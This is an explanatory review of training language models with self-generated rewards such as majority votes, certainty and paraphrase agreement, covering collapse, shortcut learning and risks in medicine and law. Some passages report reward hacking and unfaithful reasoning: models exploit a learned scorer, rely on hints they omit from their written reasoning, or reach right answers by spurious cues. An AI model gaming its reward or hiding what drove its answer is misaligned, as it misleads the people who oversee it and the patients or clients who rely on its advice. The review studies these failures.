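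The training data contained spurious correlations. For example, the word "sleeping" often appeared in pairs of sentences that contradicted each other. The researchers then tested the models on questions where such cues pointed to the wrong answer.

With little training data, explanations sometimes helped. After training on 1,000 examples of the sentence task, the model BART-large scored 73.8% on questions with misleading cues if it had learned only the answers. Learning explanations as well raised this score by 2.0 points, but shuffled explanations that no longer matched the questions lowered it by 2.5. With more training data, explanations tended to increase the models' reliance on misleading cues, although results varied by model and task. Larger models generally benefited more from explanations.

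Training BART-large on explanations of why the other options were wrong lowered its score on commonsense questions with misleading cues by 3.7 points (standard error 1.8). Training it on explanations of why the right answer was right raised the score by 2.2 points (standard error 1.0).

These models wrote their explanations after their answers, so an explanation could not affect the answer it came with. Today's reasoning models usually write their reasoning first, so it can influence the answer. But the experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that a model can still rely on a hint and leave it out of its reasoning.

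### Should machines follow human norms?

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* argues that its reward could improve reasoning more than an answer key could, because the reward takes the intermediate steps into account. Its impact statement says the method encourages "more coherent and logically grounded reasoning processes" and names education, programming and healthcare as possible uses. Its abstract, as published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, makes a narrower claim about reasoning, that correct responses often follow consistent paths.

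*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) cites earlier work in which training only on final answers often produced "flaky" reasoning, while supervising the intermediate steps substantially reduced errors. But that supervision assessed the steps themselves, whereas CoVo measures only which answer they lead towards. Responses with the same answer also share a trajectory reward, so reaching 12 in the cyclist problem through sound reasoning would earn the same trajectory reward as reaching it through two mistakes that cancelled out. The paper's experiments measured accuracy and variety, so they don't show whether the reasoning became more coherent or better grounded.

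A deeper objection is that machines need not reason as people do. If a proof checker accepts a proof, it hardly matters whether the model considered alternatives while writing it. Samineni and colleagues cite maze experiments in which valid written steps did not correlate with correct answers, and evidence that making reasoning easier for people to interpret can reduce a model's performance. Requiring models to reason like people could therefore make some of them less accurate.

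This objection is strongest where an outside check exists, but intrinsic rewards are mainly meant for training models where there isn't one. Without a check, the written reasoning may be a reader's only evidence for the answer. Even when a check shows that an answer is correct, the model may have reached it by a method that fails elsewhere, such as copying the question number.

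## What are the risks in medicine and law?

Training a model on its own judgement is attractive in medicine and law because answer keys are often missing, late or open to dispute. But this training can make the model more certain of a habit that fails unusual patients or clients. A few groups have trained models on medical questions with a majority-vote reward, and their results mostly match what sharpening predicts. Other researchers found shortcuts in medical models trained on answer keys. The argument that law carries the same risk rests mainly on how lawyers reason and on results from models trained on mathematics.

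### Why a patient's recovery is a poor answer key

A program can check a sum immediately, but a doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and may never find out if the patient doesn't return. Even when a patient recovers, the reason could be the treatment, another drug, or the illness passing on its own. Extra care from doctors can also change the outcome, as it did for the asthma patients mentioned earlier.

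*CasePlay* (2026), a study of training on published case reports, includes a patient whose case illustrates both problems. A 35-year-old woman had suffered abdominal pain and diarrhoea for six years. Her colonoscopy and her blood level of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, looked normal, but biopsies found large numbers of these cells in her gut. The steroid budesonide eased her symptoms, but they returned when her doctors lowered the dose. They later disappeared on a different drug, adalimumab. A reward based on her first improvement would have favoured the steroid. Even her final recovery is limited evidence that adalimumab worked, since nobody knows how she would have fared without it.

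Doctors therefore also judge a diagnosis by the reasons for it. In differential diagnosis, a doctor lists the conditions that could explain the findings and uses further evidence to rule them out. A dangerous condition, even an unlikely one, stays on the list until evidence rules it out.

A correct diagnosis can rest on a bad reason. For example, a model might diagnose pneumonia because the notes mention a transfer from intensive care, where pneumonia is common, and not because of the state of the patient's lungs. It would be right about many patients in that hospital, but might miss pneumonia in someone who came from home.

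### Majority-vote training on medical questions

In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) used TTRL, a majority-vote training method, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four multiple-choice medical tests. Two are versions of MedQA, with four and five answer options, and resemble the US medical licensing exam. MedMCQA comes from Indian entrance exams, and DDXPlus asks for a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms and history. The model trained on the same questions it was tested on, but without the correct answers.

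| Test | Before training, one attempt | After training, one attempt | After training, vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, five options | 63.6 | 67.2 | 68.4 |
| MedQA, four options | 65.4 | 67.6 | 71.4 |
| MedMCQA | 55.6 | 57.3 | 57.2 |
| DDXPlus | 69.5 | 76.1 | 76.0 |

The accuracy of a single attempt rose by about 3.5 points on average, though the gain on DDXPlus is uncertain because the paper gives a different starting score, 65.7%, elsewhere. The accuracy of a vote among 16 attempts barely changed during training, and the model's responses became much less varied.

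This is what we would expect from sharpening. Training made a single attempt more likely to match the majority answer without making the majority answer more accurate. On MedMCQA and DDXPlus, a majority vote over 16 attempts was no longer more accurate than a single attempt. Fan and colleagues call this a collapse, but accuracy stagnated rather than falling steeply, as it had in the long mathematics runs.

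The researchers blame the small number of possible answers. To test this, they trained a model on competition mathematics problems with either open-ended answers or four options, keeping everything else the same. Accuracy rose steadily with open-ended answers, but with four options it rose at first and later collapsed.

When the vote picks a wrong free-form answer, the other wrong attempts usually differ from it and correctly receive no reward. Reward accuracy was therefore about 25 percentage points higher than the share of correct pseudo-labels. With four options, different mistakes often lead to the same letter, so more wrong attempts match the vote and are rewarded. The gap there was only 0.1 points.

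The experiment shows that the answer format alone can ruin a training run. It doesn't rule out that medical questions are also harder to learn from, because it didn't include free-answer versions of those questions.

Removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions might not help in medicine. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) report in *Beyond Majority Vote* that, for models that answer questions about images, majority-vote training works on multiple-choice questions but often fails on open-ended ones. In one of their examples, the correct answer "hummingbird" gets fewer votes than "bird".

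The two findings may differ because wrong answers varied in the mathematics problems but clustered on a common mistake in the image questions. Free-text diagnosis could resemble the image questions, with most attempts naming a common illness when the patient has a rarer one. This is a guess, since neither experiment tested free-text diagnosis.

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) explain in *MAPLE* why a model's attempts at a medical question might share the same mistake. The attempts all come from one model with the same blind spots, so they can agree on an explanation that is coherent but wrong, or leave out the same piece of evidence. Compared with a vote by the untrained model, majority-vote training raised scores by 1.6 to 2.4 points on three tests and lowered the DDXPlus score by 1 point. Nearly all the voted scores on two of the tests are whole percentages, which suggests that those tests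 used about 100 questions each. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

In mathematics, training can also make a model lose correct answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* followed a small Qwen model on competition problems. On some problems, the trained model lost correct answers that had won the majority vote before training. The paper attributes this to repeated reinforcement of wrong majority answers on other problems. If the same happens in medical training, a wrong habit learned from some patients could displace a correct diagnosis for others.

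None of these medical experiments used a certainty reward or a trajectory reward, so the risk from those rewards in medicine is an inference from results in mathematics and code.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Medical models can learn shortcuts from an answer key too. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, call this the "Right Answer, Wrong Reason" trap. They trained Hulu-Med-7B, a medical model that handles images and text, with GRPO and an answer key. They also trained it with their own method, CARE, which rewards a response only if it passes three tests:

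- The answer matches the answer key.
- The response is neither very predictable nor very surprising to the model.
- The model reaches the same answer when it sees only the written reasoning and not the question.

The paper describes this as "intrinsic" curation, but the first test means that CARE's reward is partly external.

The researchers then chose 500 MedQA questions that both trained models had answered correctly, and three experts judged the reasoning by majority vote. In the model trained with ordinary GRPO, 45.0% of the responses relied on spurious shortcuts. In the model trained with CARE, 86.2% of the responses contained valid reasoning.

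The 45% figure shows how little a correct answer can reveal about the reasoning behind it. But the comparison didn't include the model before reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much of the problem the answer-key reward caused. The experts' category of shortcuts also included reliance on statistical priors, meaning how common an answer is in general. Doctors rightly consider how common a disease is, so some of those responses may have been reasonable but incomplete.

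In another test, the researchers added irrelevant symptoms and other noise to MedQA questions. These additions should have little effect on the answers of a model that relies on the relevant evidence.

| Model | Drop in performance |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 13.3% |
| GRPO with an answer key | 15.3% |
| CARE | 3.8% |

Most of the weakness existed before reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues conclude that ordinary GRPO strengthened superficial keyword matching, but GRPO added only two points to the drop and barely raised the model's benchmark average, from 63.9% to 64.3%. CARE's much smaller drop is the stronger result.

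CARE's third test detects reasoning that doesn't lead to its answer, but it can miss reasoning that reaches the answer without adequate support. For example, if a response states that the case is classic pneumonia, the model can recover the diagnosis from that sentence alone, even if nothing supports it. The expert ratings and the altered questions are better evidence that CARE helped.

Fan and colleagues tested their majority-vote model on other exams, but they didn't test it on altered questions or have experts judge its reasoning. We might expect it to do worse on these tests than a model trained with an answer key, because majority voting also rewards bad reasoning that leads to a popular wrong answer.

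### Learning from case reports

*CasePlay* addresses the shortage of labels differently, using 4,281 case reports from an open medical archive. A model called the proposer reads a report and writes a multiple-choice question with a target answer. A second model, the reasoner, answers without seeing the report and earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the target.

No expert labels the questions, but the reward isn't purely intrinsic because the target comes from a record of what happened to a patient. The proposer earns rewards too, for questions that the reasoner gets right about half the time and for those that it rates highly. To make the proposer cover more than the most obvious clue, the program gives it a different fact from the report each time. Without this step, 64.5% of the questions concerned the diagnosis.

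The table gives Qwen3-8B's average percentages across seven medical and scientific tests, and its percentages on one of them, LiveClin, which consists of patient cases.

| Training | Average | LiveClin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 48.6 |
| Worked examples from a larger model | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| Examples, then R-Zero | 62.4 | 66.0 |
| Examples, then a fixed set of questions from the larger model | 64.1 | 66.9 |
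| Examples, then CasePlay | 66.2 | 72.3 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. CasePlay added another 3.1 points. CasePlay's largest gain was on LiveClin, the test most like its training material, although the researchers had removed overlapping reports.

R-Zero is a useful comparison because its proposer uses only the model's existing knowledge. R-Zero did slightly worse than the worked examples alone. Of two smaller models, one gained 0.9 points with R-Zero and the other lost 0.4. The reports seem to have supplied something that the model couldn't generate on its own.

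A document doesn't guarantee a correct target, since the proposer can misread it. The paper warns that trained models may give incorrect or overconfident answers, and that case reports often describe unusual patients because unusual cases are the ones worth publishing. Training on these cases could make a model less dependent on typical cues, but it could also make the model suggest rare diseases too often.

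### From a cue to confident medical advice

A majority vote could turn a model's habit into dangerous advice, as in this hypothetical case. A 29-year-old woman is short of breath and her heart is racing. According to her notes, she is anxious about an exam, took a long flight four days ago, and has a swollen left calf. Her age and anxiety suggest a panic attack, but the flight and the swollen calf suggest a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can be fatal.

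The model attempts the case eight times. In six attempts, it focuses on the anxiety, overlooks the calf and diagnoses a panic attack. In the other two, it connects the calf with the breathlessness and diagnoses an embolism. The panic attack becomes the pseudo-label, so GRPO gives the six wrong attempts an advantage of +0.58 each and the two right ones −1.73 each. The update makes the embolism diagnosis and the reasoning that led to it less likely.

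A certainty reward or a trajectory reward could have the same effect, because the panic-attack responses use familiar, predictable sentences and never change course.

Training on other patients' cases then strengthens the habit. If most anxious young patients in the training set are having panic attacks, the vote is usually right, and the model's average accuracy may rise, as in the earlier arithmetic with a diagnostic cue. After training, all eight attempts give the same diagnosis. The woman reads that her symptoms are typical of a panic attack and that she should rest and breathe slowly. A doctor who asked the model eight times would no longer see the two warnings of a clot that appeared before training.

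Some evidence supports the separate steps of this account. Medical models' answers became less varied, but their majority answers did not improve. In mathematics, training led models to give some wrong answers almost every time. But Fan and colleagues did not track individual cues, so it remains unknown how often majority-vote training produces this kind of medical error.

### Why agreement is weak evidence in law

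Two competent lawyers can reach opposite conclusions and both argue well, so people judge a legal answer largely by its reasoning. An argument needs authority, meaning a source that the court must follow or may properly consider. These sources include statutes in force and, in common-law jurisdictions such as England and most of the United States, earlier court decisions, known as precedent. A higher court's decision generally binds the lower courts in its jurisdiction, while decisions from other jurisdictions are only persuasive.

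Lawyers can avoid a precedent by distinguishing it, which means showing that the new case differs in a way that matters to the reason for the earlier decision. For example, if a court excused a driver who braked suddenly because a child ran into the road, that decision doesn't help a driver who braked to look at a shop window. A good lawyer also works out the other side's best argument, to answer it and to warn the client about it.

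A majority vote among a model's attempts doesn't measure the quality of their legal reasoning. Five attempts that rely on a repealed statute will outvote one that relies on its replacement. Distinguishing a case often gives a reason to depart from the usual answer, so attempts that do it may well be in the minority. "It depends on when you signed the contract" won't match a yes or a no, even if it is the only responsible answer.

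Appeal courts also decide by majority, but their judges hear arguments from both sides and give reasons, and a dissent can persuade a later court. Repeated attempts by one model aren't independent in the way that judges are. If the law varies by jurisdiction, the most common answer may be correct in a populous state but wrong in the client's.

There is little sign that internal signals would do better, since Furuya and Tanimura's hidden-state score was much weaker in law than in mathematics.

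### A legal reward that includes confidence

He, Shafayat, Fan and their colleagues trained on no legal questions, so their experiments provide no direct evidence on purely intrinsic rewards in law. Law also receives less attention in broader work on rewards. In their survey, Pan and colleagues list medicine, finance and science as the fields of application, but not law.

The closest example is a method that combines confidence with an answer key. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Legal∆*, trained Qwen2.5 models on Chinese legal data. The models first imitated 450 worked examples from DeepSeek-R1, then trained with GRPO on 6,981 questions. The main part of the reward is:

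reward = correctness × σ(0.2 × ΔQ)

Here ΔQ compares the raw scores of the answer's tokens, which the network later converts into probabilities, with and without the written reasoning. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A correct answer receives a larger reward if the reasoning raised its scores. A completely wrong answer receives nothing from this part of the reward, however confident the model is.

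The researchers also trained a 14-billion-parameter model without the confidence factor. The first two rows below show F1 scores and the others show accuracy, all as percentages.

| Task | Without confidence | With confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant statute | 85.1 | 85.6 |
| Predicting the criminal charge | 61.7 | 62.8 |
| Predicting the sentence | 56.2 | 67.1 |
| Analysing similar cases | 69.6 | 72.4 |
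| Calculating sums of money | 79.8 | 79.4 |

The average rose by about three points, and nearly three quarters of that gain came from predicting the sentences courts imposed. A good score on that task shows that the model often matches courts' decisions, but not that it relied on facts a court may lawfully consider.

Dai and colleagues interpret higher raw scores as greater confidence and better reasoning. But training directly rewards higher raw scores, so their rise during training isn't independent evidence of either. Raw scores can also rise without any change in confidence. If two tokens have raw scores of 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 73%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change that probability. But if the reasoning causes this shift, ΔQ goes from 0 to 10, and the confidence factor rises from 0.50 to 0.88.

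The researchers also checked the reasoning by giving it to another model, and found that the correct answer became easier to predict. Good reasoning would have this effect, but so would simply stating the answer. They did not test calibration or ask lawyers to judge the reasoning. Their results show that confidence can be useful alongside an answer key, but they do not show that it can replace one.

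### From a cue to confident legal advice

Suppose a warehouse worker asks whether she can take a job with a competitor. Her contract forbids it for six months within ten miles. In many places, courts enforce such clauses if the time and distance are reasonable. In her state, also invented, a recent statute voids them for anyone paid below a certain wage, and she earns less than that.

In five of eight attempts, the model applies the reasonableness test and concludes from the short period and small area that the clause binds her. In two, it finds the statute and concludes that the clause doesn't bind her. In the last, it replies that the answer depends on her wage and asks for it. The majority vote makes "the clause binds you" the pseudo-label, so the five attempts with that answer receive an advantage of +0.77 each. The other three receive −1.29 each, so the request for the missing wage is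 penalized as a wrong answer.

If most of the other contracts in the training set come from states without such a statute, rewards for relying on the same cue are usually deserved. The model learns to infer "enforceable" directly from "six months" and "ten miles". It eventually tells the worker with confidence that she must wait, and she turns down the job.

A supervising lawyer might not notice the error. The cited cases exist, the model describes them accurately, and each step follows from the last. The argument would be sound in another state, but it omits a statute that applies in this one. To find the omission, the lawyer would have to research the question again, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

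### Who bears the errors

These errors affect people who differ from the typical case. In medicine, these people include patients with rare diseases, patients with unusual symptoms of common ones, and members of groups that seldom appear in the training data. In law, they include people in small jurisdictions and people whose rights changed recently. Someone who can't afford a lawyer or a second medical opinion is also less likely to find out that the advice was wrong.

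Errors that always affect the same people are harder to catch than random ones. If a model is wrong on a random tenth of its attempts, a patient who asks twice has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer both times. If it is always wrong about the same tenth of patients, those patients get a wrong answer every time they ask. A second hospital that uses the same model would repeat the mistake and appear to confirm it.

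Human review also becomes less effective when a model loses calibration. In a hypothetical example, a model handles 1,000 cases, and doctors have time to check 200 of them and correct every error in those 200.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 90 |
| How doctors choose 200 cases | Lowest confidence | At random |
| Errors they correct | 60 | 18 |
| Errors that reach patients | 40 | 72 |

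Before training, the model is less confident when it is wrong, so the 200 least confident answers contain most of the errors. After training, it is 99% confident in every answer, so the doctors can only choose at random which answers to check. The model's accuracy has risen from 90% to 91%, but almost twice as many errors reach patients.

The size of this effect in a real hospital or law firm is unknown. The experiments with PROSE (Fan and colleagues' process-reward method), CARE and LegalΔ measured models, not the people who would have to supervise them.

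### The case for training without labels

Expert labels are expensive, and privacy rules can prevent hospitals from sending records to outside experts. Fan and colleagues add that patients differ between institutions and specialties, so labels from one hospital may not suit another. A rare disease, a small jurisdiction or a language with few speakers may never have a large set of labelled questions. If the alternative is an untrained model, improving accuracy by even a few points could help people.

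*MedZERO* (2026) reports much larger gains. One model writes medical questions with possible answers, and a second tries to answer them with access to a medical database and, optionally, web search. The second model's reward combines a majority vote with a measure of how well the retrieved evidence supports its reasoning. The average of six scores on medical tests rose from 34.9% to 53.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 12.9% to 35.6% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

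Access to information explains only part of the improvement. With the same tools, the smaller model averaged 22.2% on five of the scores before training and 33.5% after. The tests of individual components varied the tools and the stored knowledge, so they don't separate the effect of the vote from that of the evidence reward.

The smaller model's starting scores were also very low. It scored 17.6% on PubMedQA, where guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. After training, it scored 33.5%. The model did not see the options, and a separate model matched its free-text answers to them, so some of the gain may have come from writing answers that were easier to match. The larger model improved from 77.5% to 85.2%, which is better evidence of medical ability.

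The system also did not verify everything it learned. It stored generated medical facts if between 30% and 80% of the valid attempts at the associated question agreed on an answer. Agreement in that range suggests that the question is moderately difficult, but it does not show that the facts are true. The paper acknowledges that incorrect evidence and biased selection could introduce lasting mistakes.

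Researchers are also adapting these methods to medical images. *Med-Evo* (2026) trains a model on unlabelled images and questions, and it chooses pseudo-labels by similarity in meaning because correct medical answers can be worded differently. This solves the wording problem, but the method could still choose a wrong pseudo-label if many of the model's answers share the same misconception.

A clinic could get some of the benefit without training by asking the original model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. In the experiment with Llama, training did not make this majority answer more accurate. Voting takes more computation per question, but the doctor can see how much the attempts disagree. Training makes more sense if the clinic can run the model only once per question, or if outside evidence improves the reward.

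Underserved fields in medicine and law have the fewest labels, so they have the most to gain from self-generated rewards. But a model has probably learned less about these fields, so its majority answer is more likely to be wrong. There may also be few specialists who could notice the errors.

Human oversight can reduce the danger if reviewers have the time and information to disagree with the model. The experts who rated CARE's responses found bad reasoning behind correct answers, but it took three people deliberately looking for it. *MedZERO* warns against using its system for diagnosis or treatment. For any clinical use, it calls for oversight by licensed professionals, regulatory review and prospective validation (testing the system on new patients and tracking their outcomes).

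## Which changes to the training signal help?

Self-generated rewards can make training collapse, and even a stable run can make particular wrong answers permanent. Some remedies that need no labels delay collapse, and a few have avoided it in the runs reported so far. But none of them reliably stops a model from reinforcing a mistake it makes confidently and consistently. Preventing that requires evidence from outside the model, such as a program's test results, a proof checker's output or some expert labels.

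### Limits on training

The simplest remedies keep the reward but restrict training. In the majority-vote runs by He and colleagues, a KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. They explain that the reward sharpens the model's answers while the penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point, so training swings between the two. KL penalties suit a reward that stays fixed during training, but an intrinsic reward changes as the model changes.

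Early stopping ends a run before accuracy falls. The intrinsic reward can't show when to stop because it keeps rising while accuracy falls, so a developer needs a small labelled test set. Stopping also doesn't undo any sharpening that has already happened.

Another option is to train on few problems, since runs on 128 or fewer stayed stable. This suits test-time training, in which a model adapts to the questions it has to answer. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and, for comparison, on about 17,000 DAPO problems. Accuracy rose in both runs, but it then fell in the DAPO run and levelled off in the AMC run. The AMC run also improved scores on AIME 2024.

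A stable run can still do harm, as it did on the 32 problems where the majority answer was wrong. Making those wrong answers permanent may be acceptable if nobody needs those problems solved, but in test-time training they are the problems the user wants solved. If a clinic adapts a model to 40 patients and the majority diagnosis is wrong for 10 of them, full sharpening makes the model misdiagnose those 10 every time.

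Shafayat and colleagues proposed two further limits on majority-vote training. One takes all the votes before training and never updates them, and the other trains only on problems with a strong majority. Both can still reward a wrong answer that wins a strong majority. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) tested the two limits on Qwen3-4B-Base in *RESTRAIN*. The model averaged 43.1% on six benchmarks with the first limit and 42.8% with the second, compared with 42.2% for ordinary majority-vote training and 51.4% for training with an answer key.

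### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Some wrong labels do little harm, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* explains why. Each update sums contributions from many questions. Contributions from correct labels accumulate because they push the model in a partly shared direction, while those from unrelated errors push it in different directions and mostly cancel.

If a program flips each reward at random with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the update from correct rewards. At an error rate of 30%, the expected update is 40% as long but points in the same direction. The paper's measurements on Qwen3-1.7B-Base match this. When the researchers flipped the same share of rewards but always chose the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses to each question, the update no longer pointed in the right direction.

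For errors that share a direction, a larger batch doesn't help. Let ε now be the share of questions with a wrong label. As the batch grows, the misdirected part of the update, relative to the correct update, approaches:

ε × (s_e/s_g) × √(ρ_e/ρ_g)

Here s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and the correct contributions, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how well each group is aligned. If the errors are as large and as well aligned as the correct contributions, a 30% error rate leaves a misdirected part 30% as long as the correct update.

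On the five models tested, the majority vote's errors were about as unrelated as those of a random reward, which helps explain the early gains. But training with an answer key still produced better final results. The paper predicts that majority-vote training will fail on widely held misconceptions, such as a misleading diagnostic cue, and on questions that training revisits until their errors accumulate, which is a risk in test-time training. A remedy therefore needs to break up shared errors more than it needs to reduce the total number of errors.

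### Asking the same question in other words

*Co-rewarding* tries to do this by getting the pseudo-label from a second view of the problem. In its first version, the model attempts a question and a paraphrase of it. The majority answer to the paraphrase becomes the pseudo-label for the original, and vice versa. In the second version, a slowly changing copy of the model, called the teacher, supplies the votes. After each step, the teacher's parameters become a weighted average:

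new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current model

With α at 0.99, for example, the old teacher's weights still make up half of the current teacher's after about 69 steps. A sudden bad habit in the model therefore takes time to affect the labels. The third version has the teacher vote on paraphrases.

The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on the MATH dataset.

| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
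|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Paraphrases | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |

All three versions beat the majority vote on every test except AIME 2024, the hardest, where they did slightly worse. The paper also reports that their training stayed stable, while training with the majority vote or the certainty rewards collapsed. The stability probably matters more than the scores, since most of the score differences are small.

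*Co-rewarding* acknowledges that labels from paraphrases still depend partly on the model being trained. The slowly updated teacher reduces this dependence but starts with the same biases as the model.

### Giving weak votes less weight

RESTRAIN, the method of Yu and colleagues, keeps one view and treats its votes with more suspicion. It makes three changes:

- Every answer serves as a possible pseudo-label, with more weight on the more common ones.
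- If even the most common answer has too few votes, the program sets all the rewards to zero and subtracts a penalty from every attempt's advantage.
- Questions on which the original model was inconsistent get smaller updates.

Suppose a model attempts 17 × 24 eight times and answers 398 five times, 408 twice and 418 once. The weights come from a bell-shaped function of each answer's share of the votes. With one plausible choice of that function, 398 gets a weight of 0.58, 408 gets 0.25 and 418 gets 0.17. The program computes GRPO's advantages once for each possible label, and the weighted sums are:

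| Answer | Majority vote | Weighted labels |
|---|---|---|
| 398 (wrong) | +0.77 | +0.24 |
| 408 (right) | −1.29 | −0.38 |
| 418 (wrong) | −1.29 | −0.46 |

In this example, the weighted update still reinforces the wrong answer, but less than a third as strongly as the unweighted one would. If seven of the eight attempts had agreed on 398, the method would have treated the question as reliable.

Training with RESTRAIN raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on the six benchmarks from 38.0% to 51.0%, 0.4 points below training with the answer key. The two results were this close because of the two science tests. On the four mathematics tests, RESTRAIN averaged 46.1%, compared with 49.0% for training with the answer key and 40.0% for training with the ordinary majority vote. On an 8-billion-parameter model derived from Llama, RESTRAIN averaged 35.8%, compared with 39.6% for the answer key and 30.6% for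 the majority vote.

Yu and colleagues also found that the question weights worked better when they came from the frozen original model than when they were updated during training. This supports the idea behind the slow teacher, that a reward works better when it doesn't track the model's latest changes.

### Three measures of a biased reward

In RLER, Tan and colleagues take the votes from more than one model. They first define three measures of bias:

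- **Reward noise** is the average gap between the reward an attempt received and the reward an answer key would have given.
- **Self-feedback bias** is 1 minus the average gap between the reward used and the reward the model would have given itself. It equals 1 when the model is its only judge.
- **Symmetry bias** compares missed rewards for right answers with undeserved rewards for wrong ones. It is the ratio of missed to undeserved rewards, minus p/(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy.

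In the example with eight attempts, the majority vote gives five undeserved rewards and misses two deserved ones, so the noise is 7/8. The self-feedback bias is 1. The symmetry bias is 2/5 − 1/3, or about +0.07.

Symmetry bias, whose negative values are meant to indicate a drift towards undeserved rewards, partly reflects how many other questions the model gets right. On a single question, a majority vote can't produce a negative value, because the undeserved rewards never outnumber the wrong attempts. A negative value appears only when we pool questions. If we add a second question that the model answers correctly eight times out of eight, the measure falls to 2/5 − 5/3, or about −1.27, although the vote made no new mistakes.

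Tan and colleagues separated the effects of the three biases by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic with correct rewards that they corrupted in controlled ways. More noise lowered final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, undeserved rewards did more damage than missed ones. Self-feedback helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong.

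### RLER: two models vote together

By default, RLER trains two models that each answer a question eight times, and it pools the 16 answers. Suppose the correct answer is 408, and the first model answers 398 six times and 408 twice, while the second answers 398 once and 408 seven times. The pooled vote favors 408 by nine to seven, whereas training the first model on its own majority vote would have reinforced 398.

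The reward blends two scores:

reward = (1 − α) × the answer's share of the pooled votes + α × (1 for the majority answer, 0 for others)

Here α is the pair's confidence in the majority answer. If we ignore an adjustment for token probabilities, α is 9/16 in the example, so 408 gets a reward of 0.81 and 398 gets 0.19. RLER then uses the disagreement between answers to select which attempts to train on. The two models train on different parts of the question set, which keeps them from becoming too similar. A final step merges them into one model.

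Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO and averaged its scores over six mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy of one attempt | At least one of 8 attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Self-certainty | 33.7 | 48.3 |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Answer key | 38.9 | 55.5 |

The 6.2% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to Co-rewarding's score and amounts to 2.2 points. RLER also kept improving as the number of unlabelled samples grew from 8,000 to 1,024,000.

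The last column shows that all the label-free methods reduced the share of problems that a model solved at least once in eight attempts, though RLER reduced it the least. Training with the answer key raised it slightly. When RLER's pooled majority was wrong, selecting attempts cut the noise from 65.5% to 50.5%, so about half of the reward was still wrong. RLER also trained on nearly as many attempts in those cases (11.3 on average) as when the majority was right (12.0).

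In Co-RL, Yang and colleagues take each model's reward entirely from another model's predictions. Their analysis shows that training then reaches the right answer from a wider range of starting points. A model that slightly favors a wrong answer can recover if its partner favors the right one.

### Combining rewards

Different intrinsic rewards fail on different answers, so combining them might help. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) propose training with several intrinsic rewards at once, arguing that relying on one leads to reward hacking, entropy collapse and degraded reasoning. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026) illustrates these different failures with a problem whose correct answer is 13. A majority vote gives 13 no reward because most attempts produce 4, while rewards based only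 on self-information give high scores to rare answers whether or not they are correct.

Combining a certainty reward with an agreement reward can penalise an answer that scores well on only one of them. It doesn't help against a wrong answer that the model gives often and confidently, because that answer scores well on both. A model that always answers 1 with near certainty would also score well on both.

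*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a separate model to score individual reasoning steps, using a language model's own evaluations instead of human labels. As a training reward, this scorer was more robust than one trained on correct labels, which the model being trained quickly learned to exploit. But the unsupervised scorer can still inherit the language model's errors in judging which steps are valid.

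### An entropy bonus that moved the problem

Ding tried to directly prevent the shared drift towards one answer by adding a bonus of β × H(p̄) to the training objective. Here p̄ is the average probability of the answer + over a batch of questions, H is the entropy of a two-way choice with that probability, and β is the weight of the bonus, not of the KL penalty. The bonus is largest when the two answers are equally common across the batch. The model can still become certain about each question, as long as it doesn't give every question the same answer.

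Ding derives the smallest weight that stops a shared bias from growing:

β = F′ / (4 × [p(1 − p)]²)

F′ is the slope of the drift F, and p is the probability of the favoured answer. The formula gives 0.44 when p is 62% and never exceeds 0.5. In simulations of the simplified equations, weights above the threshold prevented collapse at every dataset size tested.

In the small Transformer, the bonus stopped the network from giving the same answer to every input, but accuracy still fell to chance. The instability had moved to another shared direction, so the network's answers stayed balanced but followed a pattern in its own features that was unrelated to the task.

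The same could happen with a diagnostic cue. A model that chooses between two illnesses purely by age group gives both diagnoses often, so it still earns the bonus. The bonus also rewards giving each answer about equally often, although diagnoses are rarely equally common.

### Why a second view can share the shortcut

Co-rewarding and RLER work best when the two views produce different mistakes. Suppose each view gives the wrong diagnosis for 10% of patients. If the errors are independent, both views are wrong for 1% of patients and exactly one is wrong for 18%, so comparing them can reveal many errors. If both rely on the same misleading cue, they are wrong for the same 10% and their diagnoses never differ.

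Two views from one model will often share a cue. A paraphrase of the embolism case still describes an anxious 29-year-old, a slow teacher learned from the same pretraining data as its student, and RLER's two models share a backbone. Paraphrasing could break a shortcut that depends on wording, such as an irrelevant tag, if it removes the tag. To break a shortcut that depends on meaning, someone would have to change the patient's age and know that the diagnosis should stay the same. The main evidence for these methods is benchmark scores, which don't measure whether the methods remove such shortcuts.

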